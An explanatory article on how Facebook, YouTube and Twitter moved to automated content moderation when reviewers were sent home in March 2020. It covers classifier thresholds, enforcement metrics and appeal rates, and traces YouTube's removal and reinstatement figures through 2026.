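# Automated content moderation since the COVID-19 pandemic: what changed in 2020 and what lasted

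## How platforms moderate content and count what they do

Content moderation means checking posts on an online platform against its rules and removing, hiding or labelling those that break them. Large social media companies do this with software and paid reviewers. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter sent most of their reviewers home and let software remove more posts without a person checking them first. The companies called the change temporary. Checking whether it was requires care, because most of the figures platforms published in those years cover how they found rule-breaking posts, not whether software or a person decided what to do with them.

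### One post in 2019

Suppose someone uploads a photograph to Facebook in the autumn of 2019 with a line of text that insults a religious group. (Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021, and many of the fullest descriptions of its system use that name.) Some uploads never appear because Facebook blocks accounts that post as fast as spammers do, but this one goes through.

Software compares a posted photograph with material that Facebook has already banned. The usual method is hashing, which converts a file into a string of digits, or fingerprint. If the fingerprint matches one on the list, the photograph is a copy and nobody needs to judge it again. *Hard Questions* (Bickert and Fishman, 2018) describes how Facebook used hashes of images, video, audio and text against terrorist propaganda, and shared them with a consortium that included Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. Matching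 can also catch near copies, though less reliably. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives the example of a misleading health headline, a screenshot of it, and a nearly identical image in which two changed words make the headline accurate. People easily spot the difference, but software loose enough to catch the screenshot may well remove the accurate version too.

The photograph in this case is new, so matching finds nothing, and the post goes to a classifier, which is software that scores how likely the post is to break a rule. A classifier learns from examples that people have already sorted. For images and video, MIT Technology Review's *This is how Facebook's AI looks for bad stuff* (2019) described neural networks that look for features of known objects, such as guns and knives, and label them with a percentage of confidence. For hate speech, the inputs included the post's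 language and the reactions and comments on it, according to Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2019 Edition* (2019). At Meta, a separate system uses the classifier's prediction to either delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer.

Other users may meanwhile report the post, which can bring it to a reviewer even if the classifier scored it low. Facebook's moderation began with such reports, according to *How We Review Content* (King and Gotimer, 2020). Relying on them is an inefficient way to find violations. According to Meta, reviewers used to spend the vast majority of their time on user reports, and often too much of it on posts that were trivial or plainly within the rules.

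Posts that need human review wait in a queue, which software orders by how much harm a post could do, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. In 2018, Facebook was already using classifier scores to rank posts suspected of supporting terrorism. Bickert and Fishman credited the ranking with much of the drop in how long user-reported terrorist content stayed up, from 43 hours in the first quarter of that year to 18 hours in the third.

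Tens of thousands of people reviewed queued posts for the large platforms. Most of them worked for contractors, in offices where the companies could control who saw users' posts and personal data. They worked in shifts and applied rules that the platforms' policy staff had written. *The COVID-19 Mental Health Content Moderation Conundrum* (Gerrard, 2020) cites press reports that the job was often difficult or impossible to do from home, and notes that reviewers had struggled to keep up with user reports even before the pandemic. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay 52 million US dollars to current and former moderators over mental health problems they had developed on the job.

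A reviewer decides whether a post breaks a rule and, if so, records which one. Facebook may remove the post or, for some kinds of disturbing image, cover it with a warning. YouTube's reviewers can remove a video, restrict it to adults, or leave it up because it has an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purpose. Each decision becomes a training example for the classifier. When YouTube rewrote its hate speech policy in 2019, it expected its automated detection to improve as reviewers removed more content under the new rule. A platform that cuts human review therefore has fewer new examples for training its software.

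When a platform removes content, it can also penalize the user's account, so a mistaken removal can affect more than the one post. According to *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022), when software deleted a comment on Facebook in 2022, a user with no recent violations got a warning, and a user with one recent violation also lost the ability to post for a day.

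The last step is the appeal. Facebook's *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process* (2018) introduced appeals for posts removed as nudity, hate speech or graphic violence, and promised a second review, "always by a person", typically within 24 hours. In the fuller procedure that Meta later set out, the post stays hidden from others while a new reviewer looks at it. If this reviewer agrees with the removal, it stands; if not, one more reviewer makes the final decision. Bickert and Fishman wrote that Facebook held back automatic removals of terrorist content until users could appeal against them.

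### The two thresholds

Whether the insulting photograph reaches a person at all depends on its score. In simplified form, a platform sets two cut-off values on the classifier's scale, which runs from 0 to 1:

- At or above the upper threshold, software removes the post and no person sees it beforehand. This is an automated decision.
- Between the two thresholds, the post goes into the review queue and a person decides.
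- Below the lower threshold, the post stays up unless a user reports it.

Facebook's accounts of its system fit this scheme. King and Gotimer wrote that the system may remove a post when it rates a violation as nearly certain, and otherwise ranks the post for reviewers. For terrorist content, the company set the upper threshold at the level where it expected the software to be more accurate than its reviewers. YouTube also automates decisions only when confidence is high, and sends most of what its software flags to human reviewers.

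None of these descriptions gives a number for either threshold. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta, studied such thresholds more directly. They used 412 million comments that adults in the United States posted on Facebook between June and August 2022, and compared outcomes on either side of two thresholds on a classifier for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments above the lower threshold from the default view and deleted those above the upper one. These actions differ from the ones described earlier, but the principle is the same, and two nearly identical comments could be treated differently because one scored slightly higher. The thresholds did not always determine the outcome, since user reports could lead to the removal of a comment that had scored below the line, and other systems could exempt one that had scored above it.

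A platform can change the upper threshold without changing the classifier. If the scores are well calibrated, 95 of every 100 posts with a score of 0.95 break a rule. With the upper threshold at 0.95, no more than about 5 in 100 of the posts that software removes on its own will be mistakes. If the platform lowers the threshold to 0.80, software also removes the posts scoring between 0.80 and 0.95 that would have gone to the review queue, and between 5 and 20 in every 100 of those posts break no rule. This saves reviewers time but increases over-enforcement, the removal of content that breaks no rule. Raising the threshold makes the queue longer, and if there are too few reviewers to work through it, the result is under-enforcement, with rule-breaking posts left up.

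The emergency change of March 2020 happened at this point in the system. In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a move in the other direction, saying the company would tune its filters to "require much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, 2025, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*).

In 2019, how much software did alone depended on the kind of violation. Facebook had for years relied on automation first for spam, but it automated the removal of hate speech later and more cautiously. At first, reviewers made the final decision on any hate speech the software detected. Rosen reported that from the second quarter of 2019, software removed some posts by itself, but only if they were identical or nearly identical to content reviewers had already removed, or very closely matched a common form of attack. A year later, Facebook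 AI's *AI advances to better detect hate speech* (2020) still described automatic removal as happening in "some limited cases". The photograph in the example would therefore have gone to a reviewer, because the picture was new and the insult was not a stock phrase.

### What the platforms counted

By November 2019 Facebook was publishing five measures: content actioned, proactive rate, prevalence, appealed content and restored content.

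Content actioned is the number of posts, photos, videos and comments that Meta removed, covered with a warning or otherwise acted on. The total depends heavily on counting rules. Meta's *Content actioned* explains that removing a Facebook post with four photos counts as five pieces of content, while removing the same post on Instagram counts as one. The total excludes uploads that Meta blocked and content that disappeared only because Meta disabled the account that held it. It also depends on what users do. If spammers share 10 million posts with the same malicious link, detecting that link once leads to 10 million actions, and the total can fall the next quarter even if the software has improved.

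The proactive rate is the share of that content which the platform found before any user reported it. Facebook (2021) cautioned that the rate does not show what the company misses. It also does not show whether software or a person made the decision, and content counted as proactive was not always found by software. Under the rules in Meta's *Proactive rate*, if a user reports a whole Page and a reviewer then finds a rule-breaking post on it, that post counts as proactive unless someone had reported it specifically. Meta's definitions also differ. *Proactive rate* refers to content "found and actioned" before a report, whereas *Sharing results* refers to content "found and flagged". These wordings can give different results when review is slow. If software flags a post on Monday, a user reports it on Tuesday and a reviewer removes it on Wednesday, the post is proactive under the second wording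 but not the first.

Prevalence is the share of all content views that were views of rule-breaking content. Facebook estimates it by sampling views, having people label the content in them, and calculating the share that broke the rules. A post with a million views is a million times more likely to be sampled than a post with one view. Facebook (2019) considered this an advantage because content does harm by being seen. The company compared the method to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in air.

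Meta gives its estimate as a range with 95% confidence. For rare violations, the sample contains too few cases for a range, so the company gives only an upper limit. A limit of 0.04% means no more than 4 in every 10,000 views showed such content. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, the measurement covers the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, and excludes private messages. YouTube publishes a similar figure called the violative view rate.

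Prevalence is the best of these measures for under-enforcement. It includes posts that nobody detected, posts that people saw before detection or while the posts awaited review, and posts that a reviewer wrongly left up. It does not measure over-enforcement. A platform that removed every doubtful post would probably lower its prevalence, however many harmless posts it also removed. The measure has relied on people to label the samples, but Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help with the measurement from the next reports on.

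Most platforms did not publish the share of their decisions that were automated, meaning decisions to act on content that no person made or checked beforehand. That figure would have shown most directly what changed in 2020. Facebook had the data. Plumb (2019) mentions in *Information quality processes for Community Standards Violations metrics* that, for internal checks, staff separated content actioned by automated systems from content actioned by human reviewers. The five public measures did not include that split. New America complained in *Digging into Facebook's Fourth Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2019) that Facebook did not even disclose how much content was flagged by its automated tools rather than by users, governments and other parties.

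Outside reviews did not close the gap. Meta's 2022 *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* includes an auditor's opinion that the company fairly stated its figures for the last quarter of 2021 under its own criteria, but those criteria covered the same five measures. In 2023 the Anti-Defamation League, an American civil rights group, compared nine large platforms for its *Platform Transparency Reports*. The breakdowns it found and asked for still concerned manual and automated flagging. The EU's Digital Services Act later required platforms to disclose automated decisions.

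### One hundred removals

Automated detection is easy to confuse with automated decision. Suppose a platform removes 100 posts. Software flagged 90 of them before any user complained, and reviewers checked the other 10 after users reported them. The proactive rate is 90%, but the automated share depends on how many of the 90 the software removed without human review.

| What happened to the 90 flagged posts | Removals a person decided | Removals software decided | Proactive rate | Automated share |
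|---|---|---|---|---|
| People checked all 90 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| People checked 45 | 55 | 45 | 90% | 45% |
| Nobody checked them | 10 | 90 | 90% | 90% |

A platform could move from the top row to the bottom row and still report the same proactive rate. Facebook's moderation of hate speech was once close to the top row. The company reported a proactive rate of 68% for a period before its software began removing hate speech automatically, when people still decided what to do with the posts the software detected.

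The automated share can be higher than the proactive rate, because software can also settle user reports. Meta confirms that when its technology can analyse a reported post, it can act on the post or leave it up without a human reviewer. If software settled the 10 reported posts in the bottom row, the automated share would be 100%.

The example also leaves out the fact that real reviewers reject some of what the software flags. Suppose the software had flagged 120 posts and reviewers had rightly left 30 of them up, which gives the 90 removals in the example. If the platform now stops checking, all 120 come down. Together with the 10 that users reported, that makes 130 removals, and the 30 wrong ones raise the proactive rate to 92%.

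### Why a reinstatement rate is not an error rate

In May 2019, Facebook began reporting how much content users appealed and how much it restored. Counts like these can be used to calculate a reinstatement rate, the share of appealed removals that the platform reverses. This rate doesn't reliably show what share of all removals were wrong, because few people appeal and those who do are not a random sample of the people whose posts were removed.

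The share of appealed posts that a platform reinstates depends on who appeals, so it can change even when the error rate does not. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 100 of them by mistake, for an error rate of 10%, and judges every appeal correctly. If 50 people appeal and 30 of them broke no rule, the platform reinstates 30 of the 50 posts, a rate of 60%. If 100 people appeal from the same set of removals and only 5 of them broke no rule, the rate is 5%.

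Meta warns in *Appealed content* against treating the number of appeals as an indicator of accuracy, because people appeal for many reasons. Whether users appeal depends partly on how much the post mattered to them, whether the removal came with a suspension, and how easy the appeal button was to find. Meta also offers no appeal for violations with extreme safety concerns, such as child exploitation imagery.

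Facebook's count of restored content includes more than mistakes corrected on appeal. Some posts are put back without an appeal, for example when one successful appeal leads the company to restore every copy of the same post. Other posts were not removed by mistake. Meta's *Restored content* mentions posts that the company removed for a malicious link and put back once the link had become harmless. Dividing a quarter's restored content by its appeals also does not give an accurate success rate for appeals, because an appeal in March may lead to a restoration in April.

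To estimate its error rate, a platform has to draw a random sample from everything it acted on, whether or not anyone appealed, and have people judge the sample again. In 2019, an outside advisory group of academics pressed Facebook to publish figures on the accuracy of its enforcement, according to *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (Plumb, 2019). In mid-2025, Meta was still planning to include a global measure of mistakes in its next quarterly report. By December, Meta's *Precision* defined one as the estimated share of actioned content that broke the rules, based on samples that reviewers label a second time. This measure combines automated and human decisions, so it cannot show which are wrong more often.

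## What the platforms changed in March 2020

A few days before Facebook sent its reviewers home, some of them complained about having to work in the office. The Intercept (2020) had seen posts from at least six contractors who could not work from home, and a worker at Accenture, an outsourcing firm, said nobody on a team of more than 20 was allowed to. Facebook replied that reviewers had to do some of the work in the office "for safety, privacy and legal reasons". It was still giving those reasons the following week, when it sent the reviewers home.

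### The announcements

All three companies announced changes on Monday 16 March. YouTube wrote that it would "temporarily start relying more on technology" for work that reviewers normally did. Its software would remove some videos without human review. YouTube warned that some of those videos would not break its rules and that appeals would take longer.

YouTube's parent company also used the word "temporarily". Google's *Actions to reduce the need for people to come into our offices* explains that the company expected mistakes because its systems were not always as accurate as people, and because it had deliberately set them to pick out videos that might break a rule. That setting works well when a reviewer checks the videos the software finds, but much less well when the software makes the final decision.

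Twitter (2020) announced that it had increased its use of machine learning against abusive and manipulative content, and said that the software might make mistakes because it lacked its staff's understanding of context. Twitter called the change "a necessary step to scale our work" and did not use the word "temporarily" in its passage on automation.

That evening Facebook (2020) announced that over the week it would send home all contract workers who reviewed content, on full pay and "until further notice". The remaining reviewers would concentrate on imminent harm, and software would handle more of the other reviews. Facebook did not expect users to notice much, though it said responses might be slower and mistakes more common.

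By Thursday 19 March, Facebook was less confident and expected to make more mistakes. It now said it was sending reviewers home "temporarily". Software would disable accounts as well as remove posts. Some user reports would go unread, and users could object to a removal but would probably not get a second review. The same contractors also checked ads, so Facebook told advertisers to expect wrongful rejections.

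The companies were adding rules while they were losing reviewers. On 18 March Twitter broadened its definition of harm to cover posts contradicting public health guidance, and Google was removing videos that promoted unproven ways to prevent infection. Lawfare's *COVID-19 and Social Media Content Moderation* describes these steps as part of a wider move to more aggressive moderation. Any rise in removals that spring could therefore have come partly from the new rules and partly from the loss of reviewers.

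None of the announcements gave a figure for how many more decisions software would make. On a press call on 18 March, a reporter from The Verge asked Zuckerberg for a rough estimate. According to Facebook's *March 18 2020 press call transcript* (2020), he answered that it varied by type of content and referred reporters to the company's published proactive rates. He said software found 98 or 99% of the terrorist content that Facebook removed, so the company should not miss much more of it with fewer people. However, the proactive rate covers only content that was removed, so it does not measure what a platform misses.

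### Why reviewers could not work from home

Zuckerberg gave several reasons on the same call. Facebook did not employ most reviewers directly, so it had to negotiate any new arrangement with the firms that did. The biggest obstacle was the effect of the work on reviewers. Those who spent their days on posts about suicide had mental health support, resilience training and compulsory breaks at the office, and Facebook did not think it could ensure that contractors got these at home. Some review queues also contained personal data, and the NZ Herald reported that the company worried about contractors looking at people's private Facebook accounts outside the office.

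Facebook therefore moved the most sensitive work, including posts about suicide and self-injury, child exploitation and terrorism, to its own full-time employees. It assigned more people than before to suicide and self-injury, because Zuckerberg feared that isolation would harm users' mental health. This left fewer people for other kinds of violation, where he expected Facebook to be "a little less effective in the near term". Human review shrank a great deal, but some contractors went on reviewing from home, and Facebook planned to give them less distressing material.

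Google and Twitter explained less. Google kept some staff on site because their jobs required access to the most sensitive content or account data. A spokeswoman declined to tell Bloomberg whether YouTube's reviewers could screen videos remotely, according to BloombergQuint's *YouTube Increases Automated Moderation to Keep Humans Home*. Twitter promised to keep paying contractors who could not work from home, but did not say whether they included reviewers.

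The platforms described the changes as temporary but gave no end date. YouTube loosely tied its change to the period when it had "workplace protections in place". Asked how long Facebook would pay contractors to stay at home, Zuckerberg said he did not see the arrangement as having a time limit. On 21 April, Facebook announced that a small number of reviewers would voluntarily return to offices, with masks, distancing and temperature checks, but said its offices were unlikely to go back to normal soon.

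### The spam fault of 17 March

On the evening of Tuesday 17 March, a day after the announcements, Facebook users found they could not share ordinary news. WIRED's *Coronavirus Disrupts Social Media’s First Line of Defense* (2020) lists The Atlantic, USA Today, the Times of Israel and BuzzFeed among the outlets whose links Facebook was removing as spam. Some of the blocked stories were about school closures, according to the Associated Press's *Facebook bug wrongly deleted authentic coronavirus news* (2020). Instagram users also complained.

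Alex Stamos, who had been Facebook's chief security officer and was now at Stanford University, suggested a cause that evening. Sophos' *Facebook accidentally blocks genuine COVID-19 news* reproduces his post. An anti-spam rule seemed to be malfunctioning, he wrote, and because Facebook had just sent its moderators home, people might be seeing the start of "the ML going nuts with less human oversight". (ML is machine learning.)

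Rosen, Facebook's vice president for integrity, instead blamed a fault in an anti-spam system. NDTV's *Facebook bug causes legitimate coronavirus posts to be marked as spam* quotes his statement that the fault was "unrelated to any change in our content moderator workforce". The system was supposed to remove links to abusive websites but had also removed many other posts, on all topics. Later that day he reported that Facebook had restored those posts.

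The timing gives Facebook's account some support. The company had announced only on Monday evening that it would send contractors home during the week, so many may still have been at their desks on Tuesday. Facebook had also automated its handling of spam before that of other violations, and reviewers would not normally have approved each of these removals. But a spokesperson would not tell reporters what had gone wrong or how the company fixed it, as Sophos noted, so nobody outside Facebook could check its account. A staff shortage might also have delayed the discovery of a fault it did not cause. Stamos offered his explanation only as a possibility, and no evidence for it emerged in the following days.

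### Removing too much or too little

With fewer reviewers, a platform has to decide how to handle flagged posts that nobody will check. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (August 2020) describes the options as "potential under-enforcement or potential over-enforcement". YouTube could have limited removals to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would have kept accuracy high but left more rule-breaking videos up. It chose to let software remove more videos, knowing that some of them would be harmless. Before the pandemic, reviewers had been clearing millions of flagged videos every quarter, so YouTube had reason to expect many wrong removals.

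Suppose software flags 1,000 posts that people would normally review, and 600 of them break a rule. With no reviewers available, the platform would wrongly remove 400 posts if it took them all down, or miss 600 violations if it left them all up.

Removing everything produces fewer errors here, but it is the better choice only if the two kinds of error are about equally bad. Let W be the cost of a wrong removal, M the cost of a missed violation, and p the probability that a post breaks a rule. Removing the post has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, since the removal is wrong with probability 1 − p. Leaving the post up has an expected cost of p × M. Removal costs less when (1 − p) × W is smaller than p × M, which rearranges to:

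**Remove the post when p > W / (W + M).**

If a wrong removal is as bad as a missed violation, the cut-off is 0.5, and the platform should remove posts with a 60% chance of breaking a rule. If a wrong removal is twice as bad as a missed violation, the cut-off rises to about 0.67, and those posts should stay up. If a missed violation is nine times as bad as a wrong removal, the cut-off falls to 0.1, and the platform should remove even some posts that are very probably harmless. YouTube followed the same logic for violent extremism and child safety. It accepted lower accuracy in those areas than elsewhere, and so removed more harmless videos, including dares and challenges that people had posted innocently.

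A platform can do better than treating all 1,000 posts alike, because its classifier gives them different scores. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 500 posts have a 90% chance of breaking a rule and the other 500 have a 30% chance. That still makes 600 violations. Assume also that the two errors are equally harmful and that reviewers make no mistakes.

| What the platform does | Wrong removals | Missed violations | All errors |
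|---|---|---|---|
| Removes all 1,000 posts | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Leaves all 1,000 posts up | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Removes the 500 high-scoring posts and leaves the rest up | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Does the same, but people review 200 of the low-scoring posts | 50 | 90 | 140 |

The 200 reviews prevent 60 errors. Using them on the high-scoring posts would have prevented only 20, because the software already classifies nine in ten of those correctly. Scarce reviewers therefore do the most good on posts where the software is unsure or where a mistake would be especially harmful. Facebook's decision to keep its remaining reviewers on suicide, child exploitation and terrorism follows the second principle.

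The companies' safeguards can also change where the cut-off should be. When software removed a video without human review, YouTube issued a strike, a penalty that can eventually close a channel, only if it had high confidence that the video broke a rule. Suppose a wrong removal does 3 units of harm with a strike and 1 without, and a missed violation does 2. Withholding the strike then lowers the cut-off for removal from a 0.6 probability of a violation to 0.33. A platform that reduces the penalty can therefore justify removing more posts on weaker evidence. YouTube also kept some unreviewed videos out of search results and recommendations, which limited the audience for a possible violation without removing it.

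Twitter promised not to suspend accounts permanently based on software alone, though it could still suspend them temporarily. Facebook made no such promise, and its 19 March announcement said software would disable accounts more often. It had also told users not to expect a second review. A wrong removal does more harm when nobody corrects it, so by the formula Facebook should have required more certainty before removing a post. Facebook did not publish the cut-offs it used for removal, so outsiders could not check whether it had.

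The formula depends on a reliable estimate of p, which is harder to get when there are fewer reviewer decisions to train on. Zuckerberg expected Facebook's software to get worse over the long term for this reason. The formula also doesn't determine who should set W and M. YouTube set them for its own users and presented over-enforcement as the responsible choice. A user whose video of accurate health information was removed might have considered wrong removals much more harmful than YouTube did.

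### What civil society asked for

Several organizations responded within weeks. WITNESS's *As content moderators go home content could go down* (2020) compared the companies' safeguards and warned against treating automated removals as reliable. WITNESS helps people document human rights abuses on video, so mistaken removals can destroy footage they need as evidence.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, accepted that having reviewers work from home might endanger users' privacy and reviewers' mental health, but objected that automated tools miss nuance and barely work in some languages. It credited YouTube and Twitter for limiting penalties, but added that measures adopted in a crisis "often persist when the crisis is over". It wanted the platforms to promise publicly, during the emergency, that they would restore and expand human review as soon as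 it eased. In the meantime, it also asked them to tell users why they had removed a post, give them a simple way to appeal, and publish how many posts and accounts they had acted against and at whose request. EFF also cited Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, which gives people a qualified right not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated processing.

On 22 April more than 40 organizations, including EFF, WITNESS and New America's Open Technology Institute, sent the platforms an open letter (APC, *COVID 19 content moderation research letter*, 2020). They asked the companies to keep all their data on removals during the pandemic, including which removals had no human review, whether users tried to appeal, and which user reports nobody acted on. They also asked them to preserve the removed posts, videos and accounts, publish transparency reports on removals related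 to COVID-19, and later give researchers and journalists access while protecting privacy. Researchers could have used the records on human review to calculate what share of removals was automated in those months.

New America and EFF repeated the request in May. York (2020), in *The Santa Clara Principles During COVID-19*, called for a separate transparency report on moderation during the pandemic, and for notice to users whenever a company changed its rules or procedures. The Santa Clara Principles are minimum standards of openness about moderation that a group of organizations and academics drafted in 2018. York wrote that the companies' commitments to them had "fallen by the wayside", and that the speed of the pandemic explained this but did not excuse it.

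Facebook made a more limited promise. In its *Community Standards Enforcement Report, May 2020 Edition* (2020), the company said it would be transparent about the effects of its changes, which it expected to appear in the next report and possibly later ones. It did not commit to restoring human review by any date.

### Twitter's later statements

Twitter had not called its use of automation temporary in March, and its later statements did not announce an end to it. The company's single page on its pandemic measures, last updated on 12 January 2021, still included the March passage and its promise about permanent suspensions. In that update, Twitter reported that it had removed 8,493 tweets and challenged 11.5 million accounts since introducing its COVID-19 rules, but it did not say how many of those decisions software had made alone. A later notice at the top of the page states that Twitter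 stopped enforcing its policy on misleading COVID-19 information on 23 November 2022, but does not mention how Twitter reviews posts.

About two years after the switch, in reply to a reporter, a Twitter spokeswoman said the company would continue to "utilize machine learning" to enforce its rules but did not say whether it would increase human review, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Social Media Companies Blame COVID for Erroneous Content Removals*. The Free Beacon is a conservative news site, and the article was critical of the platforms. The article also claims that Twitter originally described the change as temporary, but Twitter's own passage of 16 March does not support this. Even if the quotation is accurate, it does not show whether Twitter kept the emergency arrangement as its normal way of working, because the company had also used machine learning before the pandemic.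 Twitter may instead have brought reviewers back without announcing it.

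## What YouTube's figures show

Every quarter, YouTube publishes how many videos it removed for breaking its rules and whether software or a person flagged them first. Since the end of 2019, it has also published how many uploaders appealed and how many videos it put back. These counts show in some detail what happened after March 2020, but they don't include the share of removals that no person checked.

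### The second quarter of 2020

YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June 2020, the first full quarter under the emergency arrangement. This was its highest quarterly total until then, up from 6.1 million the quarter before. Removals more than tripled in violent extremism and child safety, where YouTube had chosen to accept lower accuracy.

Total removals rose from 6.1 million to 11.4 million, or about 87%, although YouTube also wrote that they came to "more than double" those of the previous quarter. Even measured against the 5.9 million removals of late 2019, the rise is only 94%. YouTube may have rounded up or used a count it did not publish, but it gave no explanation, so 87% is the safer figure.

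The size of the rise depends more on the choice of baseline than on this discrepancy. YouTube removed about 9 million videos in the second quarter of 2019, so the rise over a full year was only about 27%. Removals were low in the two quarters just before the switch.

Videos flagged by software account for the whole increase in YouTube's removals between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020. Android Central's *YouTube removed nearly 6 million videos for violations in a three-month period* reports that software flagged nearly 5.3 million of the 5.9 million videos removed in the first of those quarters. The Next Web's *YouTube removes record number of videos after increasing role of AI* (2020) reports 10.85 million of 11.4 million for the second. People flagged the rest, roughly 600,000 videos in the first quarter and 550,000 in the second. Android Central took the 5.3 million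 to mean videos removed "without any human involvement", but the figure covers only how videos were detected, not whether a person reviewed them before removal.

The extra removals did not noticeably reduce the estimated share of views that went to rule-breaking videos. Google's *Views* gives this share, called the violative view rate, as 0.16% to 0.18% in the last quarter of 2019, 0.18% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2020, and 0.15% to 0.17% in the third. Perhaps most of the additional videos removed had hardly any viewers, or perhaps people uploaded more rule-breaking material during lockdown and the rate would otherwise have risen further. The estimate for spring 2020 is also less reliable than usual because, according to YouTube's FAQ about the report, the company had too few people to label all the sampled videos in the last two weeks of March and the first two of April.

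### What the appeals imply

YouTube reported that uploaders appealed against fewer than 3% of its 11.4 million removals in the second quarter, and that it reinstated 50% of the appealed videos, up from 25% in the first. TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives 325,000 appeals and 161,000 reinstatements for the second quarter, so YouTube reversed 1.4% of its removals. Uploaders filed 166,000 appeals in the first quarter. At the 25% rate, YouTube reinstated about 41,000 videos, or 0.7% of removals.

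The share of removals that YouTube reversed on appeal doubled, and the number of reversals almost quadrupled. Both are evidence that accuracy fell, as YouTube had predicted.

The 1.4% is a minimum for the share of mistaken removals because it includes only mistakes that uploaders appealed and YouTube acknowledged. It is approximate, since some of the reinstated videos were removed in the previous quarter. The published appeal figures are compatible with very different overall error rates because about 11.1 million removals went unappealed. The overall rate would be about 2.4% if 1% of those removals were mistakes, and about 21% if 20% were.

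Uploaders also had less reason than usual to complain that spring, since most unreviewed removals carried no strike.

There is some reason to think the true number of mistaken removals was well above the minimum. Removals rose by 5.3 million in the second quarter of 2020, and reviewers would normally have cleared some of those extra videos. If they would have cleared a fifth, YouTube made about a million additional mistakes, more than six times the number it reversed. The one-fifth share is an assumption, and nobody outside YouTube can measure the real share.

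### The reviewers return

In September 2020 Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the Financial Times that the company was bringing back more human reviewers. His reason, as quoted by Tubefilter, a news site about online video, was that machines "couldn't be as precise as humans". He said YouTube had decided to err on the side of protecting users while it depended on machines. He wanted trained people to take a second look at flagged videos that required fine judgement, "especially in areas like hate speech, or medical misinformation or harassment".

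Mohan gave no numbers in the quoted remarks. YouTube had previously said it had roughly 10,000 reviewers. Tubefilter asked how many of them had gone home, how many were back and when the workforce would return to its earlier size, but had not received answers when it published its article. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, wrote that YouTube was "reverting to human moderators", which is stronger than anything Mohan is quoted as saying. In August YouTube had written that it was sending returning reviewers to the "highest impact areas", which could still have left software to decide alone in other areas.

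### From 2019 to 2026

YouTube's figures might have returned to their earlier levels if the company had gone back to its old way of working. The table shows selected quarters up to the latest, April to June 2026.

| Quarter | Videos removed | Software flagged first | Appeals | Reinstated | Reinstated as share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–Jun 2019 | about 9 million | over 87% | not yet published | not yet published | – |
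| Oct–Dec 2019 | 5.89 million | 90% | 108,779 | 23,471 | 22% |
| Jan–Mar 2020 | 6.1 million | – | 166,000 | about 41,000 | 25% |
| Apr–Jun 2020 | 11.4 million | 95% | 325,000 | 161,000 | 50% |
| Jan–Mar 2023 | 6.48 million | – | – | – | – |
| Jul–Sep 2023 | 8.12 million | 95.5% | 420,749 | 26,483 | 6% |
| Oct–Dec 2023 | 9.01 million | 96.1% | 355,975 | 29,360 | 8% |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 9.46 million | 96.5% | 482,453 | 72,301 | 15% |
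| Jul–Sep 2025 | 12.14 million | 98% | – | – | – |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | about 8.6 million | – | – | – | – |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 11.15 million | 98.6% | – | – | – |

A dash means the row's source gives no figure. YouTube published the 2019 second-quarter figures on its blog, and the first appeal counts are in Engadget's *YouTube’s appeal process is largely ineffective* (2020). The total for early 2023 comes from Telangana Today's *YouTube removes 1.9 mn videos in Jan-Mar 2023 in India* (2023). Most of the figures for late 2023 are in YouTube's *California Assembly Bill 587 Transparency Report* and its edition for the following quarter. Those for 2024 are in Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement* and *Appeals*. The total for the third quarter of 2025 comes from The Business Standard's *Countries with the highest YouTube video removals*. Subtracting it from the 20.7 million removals that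 Google's *Transparency Center* gives for the second half of the year leaves about 8.6 million for the fourth quarter. The 2026 row is from Business Standard's *India leads the world in YouTube video takedowns, ahead of the US*.

Quarterly removals were back near their early 2020 level by early 2023, but in the third quarter of 2025 they passed the pandemic record, with no emergency to explain the rise. YouTube's reports do not give removals as a share of uploads, so a higher total may mean stricter enforcement, more rule-breaking videos or more videos overall. The totals also exclude videos removed when YouTube closes a whole channel. Channel closures removed 86.68 million videos in April to June 2026, almost eight times the number YouTube removed individually. Most of the closures were for spam and scams.

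Child safety's share of YouTube's removals also rose, from 54% at the end of 2024 to 68% in the second quarter of 2026. Child safety was one of the two areas where YouTube accepted lower accuracy in 2020, and the counts don't show whether YouTube still does.

The share of removed videos that software flagged first did not return to its pre-pandemic level. It rose from 90% at the end of 2019 to 95% during the pandemic, and had reached 98.6% by the latest quarter, in 2026. Over the same period, the share that people flagged first fell from about one in ten to about one in seventy. But the software share was already rising in 2019, and an older figure suggests that software flagged most removed videos well before then. YouTube originally reported that software had flagged 81% of the 8.3 million videos it removed in the last quarter of 2017, although it later found that it had mistakenly included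 some automated copyright removals.

Uploaders appealed 5.1% of removals at the end of 2024, up from 2.9% in the second quarter of 2020, during the emergency. The number of appeals also rose, but uploaders now win much less often. The reinstatement rate fell from 50% to 6% by the third quarter of 2023, far below its level before the pandemic, then recovered to 15% about a year later. More accurate software could explain the fall, but so could stricter reviewers or a larger group of appellants with weaker cases.

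Appeals also succeeded more often under some rules than others. In the last quarter of 2023, uploaders won about 13% of appeals over hate speech, the highest rate among the five categories in the California report, and about 4% over violent extremism, the lowest. The higher rate for hate speech is consistent with Mohan's view that it needs human judgement. The rate for violent extremism gives no sign that the low accuracy YouTube accepted for that category in 2020 had continued, but it covers only the 6% of removals that uploaders appealed.

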